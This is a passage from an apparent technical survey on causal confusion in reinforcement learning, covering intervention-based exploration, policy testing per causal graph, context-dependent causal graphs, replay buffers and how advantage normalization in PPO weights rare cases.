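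The test becomes worthwhile if conditions may change. Suppose the untested policy relies on colour, and someone deploys a fixed copy that might start in the second room, where it would lose 9.5 in reward. If rewards in training and deployment count equally, a test that loses 0.95 during training is worthwhile when the chance of such a start is above 10%. With 1,000 copies, the designer still needs only one test, so the threshold falls to 0.01%.

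Some tests of a causal hypothesis can cause serious harm. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a medical system that assigns urgent care. Heart attacks often cause arm pain, so the system learns to rely on the pain and recommends emergency treatment for a patient with a minor arm injury. The system could test this rule by withholding urgent care from a heart attack patient whose arm does not hurt, but that could kill the patient. It could instead give urgent care to someone with an injured arm and see whether the care helps, which would mainly waste staff time. Either test could refute the hypothesis, so an agent should compare their risks as well as how much it would learn. If every informative test is dangerous, the evidence has to come from a simulator or existing records.

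### Disagreement instead of novelty

Many exploration methods already add a bonus to the reward. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) lists novelty, errors in predicting what happens next, uncertainty and disagreement as possible bases for it. A novelty bonus would send the agent into the second room, but equally into a third room that contained only another red square. All three hypotheses predict 0.95 for that button, so pressing it would not distinguish between them. A flickering lamp would also attract the agent, because it doubles the number of new states.

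A bonus for disagreement comes closest to a causal hypothesis test. The agent trains several models and visits states where their predictions differ. This helps only if the models disagree about the right things. If ten networks have all learned to rely on colour, they will all make the same wrong prediction about the blue square. The hypotheses therefore have to be different by design. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues that does this for imitation learning when a spurious correlation in the data is perfect. The method trains a diverse set of policies and later uses validation data to choose among them.

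*Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, by Lyle and colleagues, applies this idea most directly to online reinforcement learning. It presents an exploration strategy that lets an agent test causal hypotheses by interacting with its environment. Gajcin and Dusparic describe what appears to be the same method, and say that it forces the agent to visit states that challenge the correlations it may have learned. Lyle and colleagues report that their strategy avoided causal confusion better than the leading existing methods and improved robustness and generalization in a range of tasks. Their abstract names neither the tasks nor the competing methods and gives no scores, so it supports the general approach but not any estimate of its benefits or drawbacks.

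Exploring to gain information may also differ from how people investigate causes. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, 2022) describes an environment with a controllable causal structure that children and agents can explore. The children explored significantly differently from agents that maximized information gain. Their exploration might suggest better strategies for agents, although the difference alone does not show that it is better at preventing causal confusion.

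### Rewarding an agent for exposing errors

Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, give a fuller account of how to reward an agent for testing a causal hypothesis. They aimed to find the correct causal graph of an environment and did not measure how well an agent performs with it. They compare the problem to predicting sunrise from a rooster's crow. The prediction works until the observer moves somewhere without roosters, so the observer has to move to discover the mistake.

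Their method alternates between modelling and acting:

1. The agent acts at random, and a learner fits a causal model to the resulting data.
2. An algorithm uses the model to design an intervention reward, which is high for behaviour that could expose an error.
3. The agent trains on this reward with PPO.
4. The learner fits a new model to the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats.

The model predicts each feature's next value as a weighted sum of all the current features. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them towards zero, and the features that keep large weights count as causes. This is a version of Granger causality, which treats one variable as a cause of another if the first helps predict the second. A barometer reading would count as a cause of storms by this standard if the data left out air pressure, so the method depends on having the right features as well as the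 right behaviour.

Volodin and colleagues use a simple environment to show why acting at random may not be enough. The agent starts at a junction where one move leads straight to a nearby goal. The other move leads onto a path of n steps towards a distant goal, and any wrong move on the path sends the agent back to the start. Both goals give a reward of 1. One feature, f₁, is on at either goal but fails with probability p. The other, f₂, is always on at the nearby goal and always off at the distant one. A linear model that predicts the reward from these features gives f₁ the weight

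w₁ = q / (p + q − pq)

where q is the share of episodes that end at the distant goal. With n = 10, a random policy ends there about once in 1,000 episodes. If f₁ fails 10% of the time, its weight is then only about 0.01, and the model relies almost entirely on f₂. If the agent deliberately goes to the distant goal in half its episodes, the weight of f₁ rises to 0.91.

The misleading feature helps prediction because f₁ is noisy. If p = 0, the formula gives f₁ a weight of 1 as soon as the data contain any visits to the distant goal. Volodin and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. If the true graph is the only one that predicts every feature perfectly under every policy, then a random policy with unlimited data is enough to find it. A random policy sometimes takes the same actions as any other policy, so a graph that makes no errors on its data cannot make errors under another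 policy. They note that in practice a random policy may take too long to explore the environment.

When no graph is perfect, the best-fitting one can depend on how the agent behaves. Volodin and colleagues therefore define the causal graph G* by its performance under the least favourable policy:

G* = arg min_G max_π L_π(G)

L_π(G) is graph G's prediction error on data from policy π. In the example with two goals, a model that relies on f₁ has an error of 0.1 wherever the agent goes. A model that relies on f₂ has no error at the nearby goal but an error of 1 at the distant one, so f₁ is the better choice under the definition. An agent cannot try every policy, so the method approximates the maximum with a sequence of policies, each intended to expose an error in the current graph.

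They compared three intervention rewards:

- **Edge.** The algorithm picks an arrow in the graph, for example from feature fᵢ to feature fⱼ with a positive weight, and pays the agent fᵢ − fⱼ. The agent earns most by making the supposed cause high while its supposed effect is low.
- **Node.** The algorithm picks one feature and a target value x. It pays the agent for bringing the feature close to x while keeping everything else as it was.
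- **Loss.** The agent earns the model's total squared prediction error, so it looks for any situation the model predicts badly. Volodin and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles existing curiosity methods.

The tests used a small grid world where the agent's health falls at every step. Food restores health, keys open chests, and opening a chest gives a reward. A button switches a lamp on and off for no reward. In two of the three versions, the agent usually picks up a key before it eats, so a learner can wrongly conclude that keys improve health. The display sometimes shows food where there is none, which makes the true cause noisy, like f₁. To discover the mistake, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat without one.

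In the third version, a 5×5 grid with randomly placed items, the spurious correlation did not arise, and both a random policy and a policy trained on the ordinary reward led to the correct graph. In the two misleading versions, these baselines almost never did, while the intervention methods succeeded more often. Volodin and colleagues also ran each method 10 times with 0, 5 or 20 interventions on a fixed map where the agent must collect the key before the food. With the edge and loss rewards, more interventions reduced the median number of episodes needed to find the correct cause of health.

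The loss reward worked best on this map. The edge and node methods found the right graph quickly when testing the right arrow or feature, but choosing which one to test was difficult. Choosing arrows whose weights varied most between models trained on different parts of the data helped. With more features or a more complex environment, both methods stopped finding good policies, so Volodin and colleagues did not test them extensively on the larger 10×10 grid. The node method also had trouble keeping the other features the same. When it penalized changes in their averages and variances, the agent found a new way to produce the same averages and variances.

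These results support targeted exploration over random behaviour and ordinary reward seeking. They provide less support for testing one explicit hypothesis at a time, since the most successful reward did not specify a hypothesis. However, rewarding prediction error also encourages the agent to watch events that nobody could predict. The tests also took many episodes for such simple worlds, 8,000 on the fixed map and 50,000 on the larger grid. During an intervention, the agent pursues the intervention reward and may neglect its task, which is harmless in a grid world but might not be for a robot.

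### Trying out a policy for each hypothesis

De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy for imitation learning that tests policies instead of predictions. Each of the n inputs may or may not be a cause of the expert's actions, which again gives 2ⁿ possible graphs. They represent each graph G as a list of n zeros and ones, and train a single network to imitate the expert under all the graphs. For each training example, they draw G at random, set the inputs it leaves out to zero, and give the network the remaining inputs together with G. The network therefore learns a separate policy π_G for every graph.

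On the expert's recordings, many of these policies look equally good, including some that copy the previous action. The learner therefore chooses between them by letting them play:

1. Give each input a weight wᵢ of zero, which makes all graphs equally likely.
2. Draw a graph, with probability proportional to exp(w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ).
3. Play one episode with its policy and record the total reward.
4. Use linear regression on all the episodes so far to estimate how much each input adds to the reward, and make these estimates the new weights.
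5. Repeat from step 2, and finally choose the most probable graph.

If policies that receive the previous action as input score worse than those that do not, that input's weight becomes negative and later episodes mostly leave it out. With a weight of −2, for example, a graph includes it 12% of the time.

The regression makes the search practical. Hopper has 14 inputs and therefore 16,384 possible graphs, but the learner only has to estimate 14 weights and a constant. Each episode also returns a score instead of a yes or no, and helps to estimate every weight at once. The regression assumes that the inputs contribute separately, so it has no term for an input that helps only when the policy also sees another one. De Haan and colleagues consider this acceptable because the learner keeps only a single graph in the end.

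In Hopper and in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the method found the correct causes after tens of episodes, far fewer than the 1,500 or so that GAIL used in Hopper. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first used a variational autoencoder to compress each screen into a few dozen numbers, which served as the candidate causes. The table gives the rewards they reported in May 2019, after 1,000 test episodes. All the policies use compressed screens.

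| Policy | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen without the previous action | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Screen with the previous action | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| The same screen, after testing graphs | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |
| The same network with every input kept | −8.3 | 28.2 | 40.4 |

Testing recovered nearly all the lost reward in Pong and about half of it in Enduro. In UpNDown, the chosen policy beat the one that never saw the previous action. The scores are for the best models the method produced, so they somewhat overstate how well it works. Training with random masks was not enough in Pong and Enduro, where the same network did no better than an ordinary imitator until the learner chose a graph (last row).

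De Haan and colleagues also tried asking the expert instead of collecting rewards. The learner first visits states by following a mixture of all the policies. It then asks the expert what to do in the states where the individual policies differ most from the mixture, measured by the KL divergence. The learner assigns higher probability to graphs whose policies agree with the answers. It needed at most about 20 questions in MountainCar and 140 in Hopper. DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about states the imitator reaches, needed hundreds of questions in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to get similar rewards.

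The method needs fewer queries because it asks the expert only questions that distinguish between the candidates. But the answers closed only part of the gap with an imitator trained without the misleading input, and asking the expert did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning reward. They also note that an expert may be unavailable for the most informative questions. For example, a car that learns from a human driver cannot put the driver in dangerous situations to see what happens.

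### From imitation to reinforcement learning

In imitation learning, running each candidate policy identifies the confused ones, because they fail as soon as they take over from the expert. An online agent's candidates may all succeed, as policies based on colour and on shape both do in the first room, so the agent also has to choose where to compare them.

Gajcin and Dusparic adapted the method to reinforcement learning with this in mind. Their program, ReCCoVER, checks a trained policy before deployment. It first trains a DQN that learns a separate policy for each subset of features, drawing a random subset for every episode. It then proceeds as follows:

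1. Find critical states, defined as those with a higher value than any state the agent can reach in one step.
2. In each critical state, set one feature to a different value in the simulator, and keep the altered state only if the agent has rarely or never seen it.
3. Run the original policy and the subset policies from there for a fixed number of steps.
4. If a subset policy earns much more than the original, report a possible spurious correlation and recommend that subset of features.

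Failure after a feature is changed doesn't by itself show causal confusion, because the change can make the task harder or even impossible, for example by moving the goal out of reach. The last comparison checks for this. If a subset policy succeeds from the same altered state, the task is still possible and ignoring some features helps. The comparison can work even if colour and shape always matched in training, because a policy that never saw colour had to learn from shape. Gajcin and Dusparic used this method to find damaging correlations in a taxi task and in a grid world with traffic.

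The method needs a simulator that can set features directly. The designer may also have to restrict the list of subsets, because 20 features give about a million subsets, most of which would never get a training episode of their own. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning via Causally Correct Input Identification and Targeted Intervention* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) also applies targeted intervention to reinforcement learning, mainly for robot navigation.

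Gajcin and Dusparic object that de Haan and colleagues look for one set of causes that applies in every state. In the medical example, the system should ignore arm pain when the patient has a heart attack but consider it when the patient has an injured arm. A policy that never sees arm pain would treat injuries badly, while one that always sees it may rely on it in the wrong cases. Allowing a different subset of features in each region of the environment avoids this but greatly increases the number of hypotheses. Two features have four possible subsets, so ten regions give 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million.

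### When the true cause is missing from the list

Testing can eliminate a false hypothesis, but the one that survives may also be false. Suppose that only smooth buttons give a reward, and that both squares are smooth while the red circle is rough. An agent that considers only colour and shape will press the blue square, receive a reward of 0.95 and conclude that shape determines the reward. The test has ruled out colour, but the agent would still wrongly expect a reward from a rough square.

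If no hypothesis on the list fits, further testing may just move the agent from one wrong hypothesis to another. Volodin and colleagues give an example in which the agent's first action leads to one of two states that look identical but have different outcomes. If the agent chooses the action leading to the first state with probability p, the model learns to predict that state's outcome with probability p. This prediction becomes wrong if p changes. Their minimax definition assigns probability one half to each outcome, which limits the worst-case error but doesn't explain what determines the outcome. To explain that, the model would need the agent's previous action as an extra feature, which exploration cannot add.

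People supplied much of this list in the experiments. Volodin and colleagues wrote by hand the function that computes features from the screen, and added combinations such as "food is present and the agent has a key" so that a linear model could express the answer. De Haan and colleagues learned their features for the Atari games, but their search works properly only if each input contains either a cause or a distraction, not a mixture. They checked this in MountainCar by rotating the inputs so that each blended the car's state with its previous action. After 30 test episodes, the average reward was −145 with the blended inputs and −137 with the originals; after 20 questions to the expert, it was −165 and −140.

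## Learning a causal graph while learning the task

An agent usually gives up some reward to test a causal hypothesis. It can benefit more from the test if it stores the results in a causal graph of its actions and the variables around it, and then uses the graph to choose actions. A better graph should lead to better actions, and the actions provide new data for the graph. But errors can persist, because an agent that acts on a wrong graph may avoid the actions that would correct it.

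### Finding the alarm that set off the others

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Doing*, applied this idea to faults in a communication network. One fault can set off a cascade of alarms, so the agent should deal with the alarm that started it. Their simulated network has 50 devices and 18 types of alarm, which makes 900 possible alarms and 900 actions, one for each. If N_t alarms are active at step t, the reward is

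(N_t − N_{t+1}) / N_t − t/100

Clearing 10 of 40 alarms at step 5 therefore earns 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. The agent repeats the following steps:

1. Use the current graph to find the active alarms that come earliest in the causal order, and rule out the actions for all other alarms.
2. Choose one of the remaining actions and record what happens.
3. For each pair of variables, estimate how much acting on one has changed the other.
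4. Draw arrows from causes to effects, and remove those the data do not support.
5. Update the policy.

In step 3, the agent compares what it observed after an action with what its model predicts would have happened without it. Suppose it clears a hardware alarm and then sees two broken-link alarms where the model predicted five. The hardware fault seems to cause broken links. If clearing the broken-link alarms leaves the hardware alarms as predicted, there is no arrow from broken links to the hardware fault.

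These comparisons also detect indirect effects, so if A affects C only through B, they suggest an extra arrow from A to C. Step 4 deals with this by scoring each graph on how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for every arrow. Removing the extra arrow raises the score because it avoids a penalty without worsening the fit.

Cai and colleagues prove that the agent can recover the true graph from enough data once it has the correct causal order. They assume that:

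- the state consists of separate, meaningful variables
- there are no hidden common causes
- no effects cancel out in a way that hides an arrow
- the agent has an action that sets each variable and cuts it off from its usual causes

The last assumption removes the main difficulty in the button example, since an agent that could set colour directly would paint the red square blue. The assumption is plausible for alarms that an engineer can clear, but not for the weather. Cancellation can also occur in simple cases. If a button toggles a lamp, its average effect on the lamp may be zero.

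A further theorem limits how much value the agent can lose by using a wrong graph. The loss is at most

R_max / (1 − γ)² × (D + B)

where R_max is the largest possible reward, D is the number of actions that only one of the two graphs allows, and B is the number that both allow. This bound turns out to be too loose to be useful. D + B is at least 1 as long as either graph allows any action. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, the bound is therefore at least 10,000 × R_max. But if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, no two policies can differ in value by more than 200 × R_max. The bound also stays above zero when the graph is correct.

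The experimental results are more encouraging. Cai and colleagues measured the graphs with the F1 score, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are real with the share of real arrows found, and equals 1 for a perfect graph. The score of a graph learned from 2,000 recorded observations rose from 0.64 to 0.84 after the agent interacted with the network using PPO. The score of a random starting graph rose from 0.19 to the same level. Agents with graphs also earned more reward and needed fewer interventions than agents using the same algorithms without them.

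The comparison does not show how much of this gain came from learning the right causes, because the rule in step 1 also builds in the designers' knowledge that the agent should start with the earliest cause. Cai and colleagues also did not change the network after training, so the results concern efficiency more than causal confusion. In addition, the agent does not choose actions to learn about the graph. If the graph wrongly places a root cause late in the order, step 1 rules out the action that would expose the mistake. The agent can then discover it only through occasional random actions or what it learns from other alarms.

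### Graphs that change with the situation

Pushing a door opens it only if the door is unlocked, so a causal graph should include an arrow from pushing to opening for unlocked doors but not for locked ones. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the agent a separate graph for each context. A neural network assigns every state to a context u and estimates the probability M_u[i, j] that variable i affects variable j in that context.

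The agent receives a curiosity reward for being in contexts where it is unsure about the graph:

R = Σ H(M_u[i, j])

The sum runs over all pairs of variables, and H is the entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An arrow with a probability of 0.5 adds 1 to the reward, one with 0.9 adds 0.47, and one with 0.99 adds 0.08.

This formula directs the agent to uncertain contexts, but it gives the same reward for every intervention within a context, so it doesn't help the agent choose which variable to change. It also measures the agent's current uncertainty rather than how much an experiment would reduce it. In a building where colour and shape always match, the probabilities of the arrows from both could stay near 0.5, and the agent would keep collecting the reward without learning anything. A spurious arrow that the network is 99% sure of adds almost nothing to the reward, so the agent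 has little incentive to test it.

The agent checks its arrows by intervening. It sets variable i to a new value x and calculates

Δ = log P(next X_j | state, do(X_i = x)) − log P(next X_j | state)

for the value of X_j that it then observes. Suppose a door opens after a push, and the model gave this a probability of 0.9 with the push and 0.3 without. Then Δ is log 3, or about 1.1 in natural logarithms. Because Δ is positive, training raises the probability of an arrow from pushing to opening. A negative Δ lowers it.

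Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent can identify the graph for a context if, for every arrow, some intervention sets exactly one of the two variables it connects. They also prove that the agent can tell the contexts apart. If it merged locked and unlocked doors, the combined graph would contain the arrows from both, so a penalty on arrows favours keeping them separate. But this proof assumes that a graph learned from mixed data contains all the true arrows from those contexts and no others, which excludes the spurious arrows that are the problem in causal confusion.

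The main tests used Chemical, an environment with ten objects, each in one of five colours. Changing one object's colour also changes others, according to a graph. When a particular object is red, the graph is fork-shaped in the Fork version and chain-shaped in the Chain version. Otherwise, it is fully connected. The table shows how accurately each method predicted unfamiliar states when noise corrupted two or six objects. FCDL also learns a graph for each context but has no curiosity-driven exploration, while CDL learns one fixed graph.

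| Method | Fork, 2 noisy | Fork, 6 noisy | Chain, 2 noisy | Chain, 6 noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.2% ± 13.9 | 50.0% ± 8.6 | 52.0% ± 6.6 | 49.7% ± 5.1 |
| Without training on the interventional check | 58.2% ± 14.5 | 46.0% ± 8.6 | 47.8% ± 7.5 | 47.9% ± 6.6 |
| FCDL | 57.8% ± 9.9 | 47.7% ± 6.7 | 50.7% ± 10.1 | 48.1% ± 5.9 |
| CDL | 35.6% ± 1.9 | 42.2% ± 1.4 | 34.9% ± 1.6 | 42.1% ± 1.3 |

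The full method and FCDL both did much better than CDL, which is good evidence that letting the graph depend on context helps. The evidence that active exploration helps is weaker, because the full method beat FCDL by only 1 to 5 percentage points and the results varied by more than that across the eight runs. With four noisy objects, a version with one component removed did slightly better than the full method in both Fork and Chain.

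Zhao and colleagues also used the learned models for planning. In a robot-arm task where two objects attract each other only if both are red, their method earned an average reward of 3.19, compared with 2.85 for the next-best method. They acknowledge that interventions use resources and that some states are out of reach, but an agent can sometimes set a variable indirectly. In one of their examples, the agent can set only the first of two variables, but the environment swaps the two values after each step, so the agent can produce all four combinations within two rounds.

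### Experiments that isolate one cause

The earlier *Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2020) designed a reward that leads agents to discover informative experiments by themselves, instead of drawing a graph. For example, if a block does not move when a robot pushes it, the reason could be its weight or friction with the floor. Lifting the block removes the influence of friction.

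The agent tries the same sequence of actions in several environments, for example on blocks of different weights, and sorts the outcomes into two groups. Its reward is

smallest distance between the groups − largest distance within group 1 − largest distance within group 2

Suppose a lifting motion raises three light blocks by 10, 11 and 12 cm and two heavy ones by 0 and 1 cm. The reward is the gap between the two groups minus the spread within each, or 9 − 2 − 1 = 6. If a push moves the five blocks by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 cm, splitting them after the second block gives a reward of 2 − 2 − 4 = −4. The actual method compares whole trajectories instead of single distances. The idea is that an outcome with a single cause is simpler to describe, so two tight groups suggest that the experiment has isolated one factor.

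The agent then looks for a new experiment within each group. Once it has separated heavy blocks from light ones, for example, it can compare blocks of similar weight to learn about size. In simulations with a three-fingered robot, agents learned to lift blocks to compare their weights and to roll them to tell spheres from cubes. Agents that learned similar skills from an ordinary task reward needed about 2.5 times as much training.

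Sontakke and colleagues also tested whether this knowledge helps with other tasks. They trained agents to place blocks weighing 0.1 to 0.5 kg and then tested them on blocks of 0.7 and 0.75 kg. Agents that received the results of their earlier experiments did significantly better than agents trained on the same blocks without those results.

Combining the curiosity reward with a task reward worked less well. The task reward encouraged the agent to lift every block, while the curiosity reward was highest when the agent lifted some and failed to lift the others. Here, a good experiment was a poor way to do the task, so it makes sense to run the experiments first.

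The method assumes that the agent can repeat the same actions in many environments where the factors vary independently. If all the heavy blocks were also large, the agent could not tell whether weight or size was responsible for two tight groups. The number of experiments can also double with each new factor, because the agent looks for a separate experiment in every group.

### Novelty and causal information

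A novelty bonus can draw an agent to a new state where it learns nothing about causes, like the third room with only another red square. The bonus can also be too low for a familiar state where the agent could still learn about them. Suppose an agent has passed the same lamp and switch a thousand times without touching the switch. Its novelty bonus there is almost zero, yet pressing the switch once could show whether it controls the lamp.

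The expected information gain of an experiment captures this difference:

current uncertainty about the hypotheses − expected uncertainty after seeing the result

If two hypotheses are equally likely and predict different results for the switch, pressing it provides one bit of information about which is correct. Visiting a new room provides no such information if both hypotheses predict the same result there. Yang, Huang and colleagues use causal knowledge in a related way to choose data for training a model of the environment before the agent has a task.

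The value of an experiment also depends on what else the agent plans to do. *CIG* (2026) notes that Plan2Explore, which rewards disagreement among several models, scores each step separately. A plan to press ten identical switches could earn the full bonus ten times, even if the first press would show what all ten do.

Rewards for novelty or surprise can also draw an agent to random events, such as static on a television. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) discusses an alternative called empowerment, which rewards an agent for finding actions that reliably produce different outcomes. Formally, empowerment is the mutual information between actions and outcomes, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

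They tested whether people look for such actions in a study of 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Participants watched three machines turn a star into another star. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot:

- One always produced the same size of star, whichever slot the narrator used.
- One produced a large, medium or small star to match the slot.
- One produced the three sizes at random.

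If someone uses the three slots equally often, the matching machine has a mutual information of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the other two have none. A reward for variety alone would be as high for the random machine as for the matching one.

When the experimenters added an extra-small slot to each of the three machines and asked for an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the new slot on the matching machine. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The matching machine was also the most popular one to keep for making new things, chosen by 49% of children and 75% of adults. Fewer chose it for play (31% of children and 59% of adults), and both groups became more interested in the random machine.

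In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, the slot determined a star's size on one machine, while brightness varied at random. On the other machine, the slot determined brightness and size was random. When asked for an extra-large star, 46% of children and 63% of adults picked the correct slot, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. To do this, they had to ignore a noticeable feature that their choice of slot did not affect.

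These results show that people can recognize controllable relations and use them to produce something new. They provide less evidence about how people choose experiments. In the first study, a narrator demonstrated the machines. In the second, participants had to put three stars in each of six slots, so they could choose the order but not which evidence to collect.

Empowerment is also not the same as learning what causes reward. A switch that only turns on a meaningless marker still gives the agent control. An agent that looks only for things it can control may neglect causes it can't influence, such as the weather.

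### Learning from images and imperfect interventions

The methods of Cai, Zhao, Sontakke and their colleagues all start with meaningful variables, such as alarms, colours or the position of a block. A robot with a camera must first extract such variables from pixels, and errors at this stage can add false arrows to the graph.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, address this problem with images of simulated scenes, such as rows of dominoes. Their method works in four stages:

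1. Train a network on labelled images to read off each variable, such as a domino's tilt.
2. Set the variables one at a time to known values, and use the resulting images to correct the network's readings.
3. Use correlations in ordinary images to find out which variables are connected.
4. Intervene on the variables with the most undecided connections to find out which way the arrows point.

The last stage is necessary because the images show scenes after everything has settled. If the tilts of two dominoes are correlated, the images alone may not show which one affects the other. In a controlled test with dominoes, adding 1,800 intervention records recovered the true graph in all three runs. Adding the same number of ordinary images instead left six connections without a direction.

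However, choosing interventions based on what the graph left undecided needed as many records as intervening on each variable in turn, so the benefit came from intervening itself. The two methods may have performed equally because the scene had few variables, and taking them in turn soon covered them all. In *Learning What to Investigate Next (2026)*, research agents had to recover causal graphs with a limited number of interventions. Targeted experiments helped fix the last errors, but agents that began exploring before identifying those errors could use up their interventions without improving the graph.

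Ding and colleagues needed a list of variables, labelled training images and confirmation that each intervention had reached its intended value. Even so, their graphs contained four to nine wrong, missing or reversed arrows in six of the eight sets of scenes. One alternative method read the variables slightly more accurately than theirs, but its error was about twice as large when predicting the effects of interventions.

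Interventions can also fail to cut a variable off from its usual causes. *CausaLab* (2026), an environment for testing causal discovery, includes interventions of this kind. Suppose a barometer reading X normally equals b + 2P, where P is the air pressure. A perfect intervention sets X to a chosen value v. In CausaLab, the agent would replace only b, so X becomes v + 2P and still varies with the pressure. X therefore remains correlated with storms, and an agent that assumes it has full control of X could conclude that the reading causes them. The agent can avoid this mistake by choosing v at random and checking whether the frequency of storms varies with v.

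The method of Cai and colleagues could produce a similar error if a repair had side effects. If clearing an alarm on one device also restarted its neighbour, the agent might add a false arrow between the two alarms. Zhao and colleagues' check has the same weakness, since it attributes any change after an intervention to the variable the agent meant to set.

Sontakke and colleagues' agents cannot set a block's weight, so they hold it roughly constant by comparing blocks they have already grouped as equally heavy. Blocks in the same group can still differ in weight, and a block in the wrong group distorts every later experiment on that group.

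## Reducing confusion with broader data and different updates

An agent can become less confused without building a causal graph or testing hypotheses. Its data often already contains cases that separate a cause from a feature that merely accompanies it, or the agent could reach such cases with a few random actions. Simpler remedies make these cases more common in the training data or increase their effect on the network. These remedies require little extra effort, but they only work if the agent encounters such cases often enough.

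### Keeping old experience

In experiments by Suau and colleagues, DQN still performed well away from its usual paths, while PPO did not. They attribute this to DQN's replay buffer, which still contained experience from early in training, when the agent wandered all over the maze.

This protection depends on the size of the buffer. Once a standard replay buffer is full, each new step replaces the oldest one. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN began by acting entirely at random and reduced its exploration rate to zero over the first 20,000 steps. A buffer of 10,000 steps therefore holds nothing from this phase after step 30,000. A buffer of 100,000 steps discards nothing until step 100,000, when a fifth of its contents still comes from the exploration phase.

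The results match this arithmetic. Agents with the large buffer still found the right goal after the ice pushed them onto the other route, while agents with the small buffer got worse at this once they stopped exploring. Buffer size also affected DQN in Key2Door and Diversion.

A larger buffer only postpones the problem if the agent never explores again. By step 120,000, even the large buffer would have lost all its exploratory data. Suau and colleagues suggest looking for better rules for which experiences to store and remove. A designer could, for example, reserve part of the buffer for early experience.

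### Adding random actions

Another option is to keep producing new counterexamples. When Suau and colleagues kept 10% of DQN's actions random, it generalized well in the Frozen T-Maze even with the small buffer. PPO has no fixed exploration rate, so they had the environment replace 20% of the agent's actions with random ones. PPO's performance on the ice no longer declined after it settled on a policy.

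Random actions and noise also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door. Suau and colleagues say only that random noise is not always enough to remove a spurious correlation. It probably failed in Key2Door because producing a counterexample there takes too many random moves.

In the Frozen T-Maze, a single wrong move at the start can put the agent on the lower route after a green signal, because the first move determines the route. If the agent has four possible moves and noise replaces 20% of the moves it takes with random ones, this happens in about 5% of episodes. An episode takes about eight steps, so PPO would collect almost one such case, on average, in every 128 steps.

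In Key2Door, the agent has to get close to the door without the key. In the later version of the corridor, the agent starts at location 2, and the decisive case is being at location 6 without the key. With only two possible moves, 20% noise makes an otherwise optimal agent go the wrong way 10% of the time. Going straight from location 2 to location 6 takes four wrong moves in a row, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. At eight steps per episode, this happens about once every 80,000 steps.

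More noise would make such cases more common, but it can also change which policy is best. Suau and colleagues refer to a textbook example in which an agent walks along a cliff. The shortest path follows the edge, but an agent that sometimes moves at random does better to walk farther from it. Random actions may also be unacceptable in safety-critical applications.

### How the advantage function weights rare cases

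The remedies so far change the data. Suau argued in 2025 that a common change to the update rule also reduces policy confounding.

Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, adjust the network after each action to make that action more or less likely. In the basic version, the size of the adjustment is proportional to the action value Q(s, a). Most implementations use the advantage instead, which is the action value minus the average value of the state:

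A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Researchers introduced this subtraction to make the updates less noisy. Suau's result concerns what happens when the network that estimates V ignores some of the variables. Its estimate is then an average over all the states that look the same under its representation Φ. Let p be the probability of the pair (s, a) among all the state-action pairs that share the representation Φ(s), and let Q̃ be the average value of the other pairs. Then

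V(Φ(s)) = p Q(s, a) + (1 − p) Q̃

and subtracting this from Q(s, a) gives

A(s, a) = (1 − p) (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

The factor 1 − p is smaller for more common pairs, so the agent learns less from seeing them again. Rare pairs keep almost their full weight.

Suau calculated the effect at location 6 in Key2Door for a network that represents only the agent's location. The table shows the numbers for moving right, towards the door.

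| Chance of taking the best action | With the key: Q | With the key: advantage | Without the key: Q | Without the key: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

Under the random policy, the agent has the key on 83.2% of its visits to location 6 and moves right half the time, so p = 0.416 for moving right with the key. The other pairs have an average value of 0.477, so the advantage is 0.584 × 0.523, or 0.305. Under the best policy in the table, p is about 0.9 and the other pairs have an average value of about 0.95, so the advantage is about 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. The advantage drops partly because 1 − p is smaller and partly because almost everything the agent does at location 6 now turns out well.

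With raw action values, each move to the right with the key makes moving right more likely by the same amount, however often the agent has already done it. Moving right without the key is a mistake, but its value is zero, so it produces no update. With advantages, once the policy is good, the common case of moving right with the key has almost no effect, while moving right without it has an effect more than 150 times as large.

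The two kinds of update are identical when averaged over unlimited data, because subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state does not change which action is better. Suau acknowledges that the scaling would not matter if agents could follow this exact average. But agents learn from small batches, in which every visit to location 6 may be one with the key. Raw action values then push the network towards moving right regardless of the key, and nothing in the batch counteracts this.

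### Why PPO failed anyway

PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in the 2024 experiments. Suau attributes the failure to most implementations also normalizing the advantages in each batch. They subtract the batch's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which puts every batch on the same scale.

Suppose a batch contains 32 visits to location 6, all with the key, under the policy that takes the best action 90% of the time. The agent moves right 29 times, with an advantage of 0.006, and left three times, with an advantage of −0.044. The standard deviation of these advantages is about 0.015. After normalization, each move to the right has an advantage of 0.32, over 50 times as large as before. A rare mistake would still get a large weight in a batch that contained one, but the many batches without one no longer have only a small effect.

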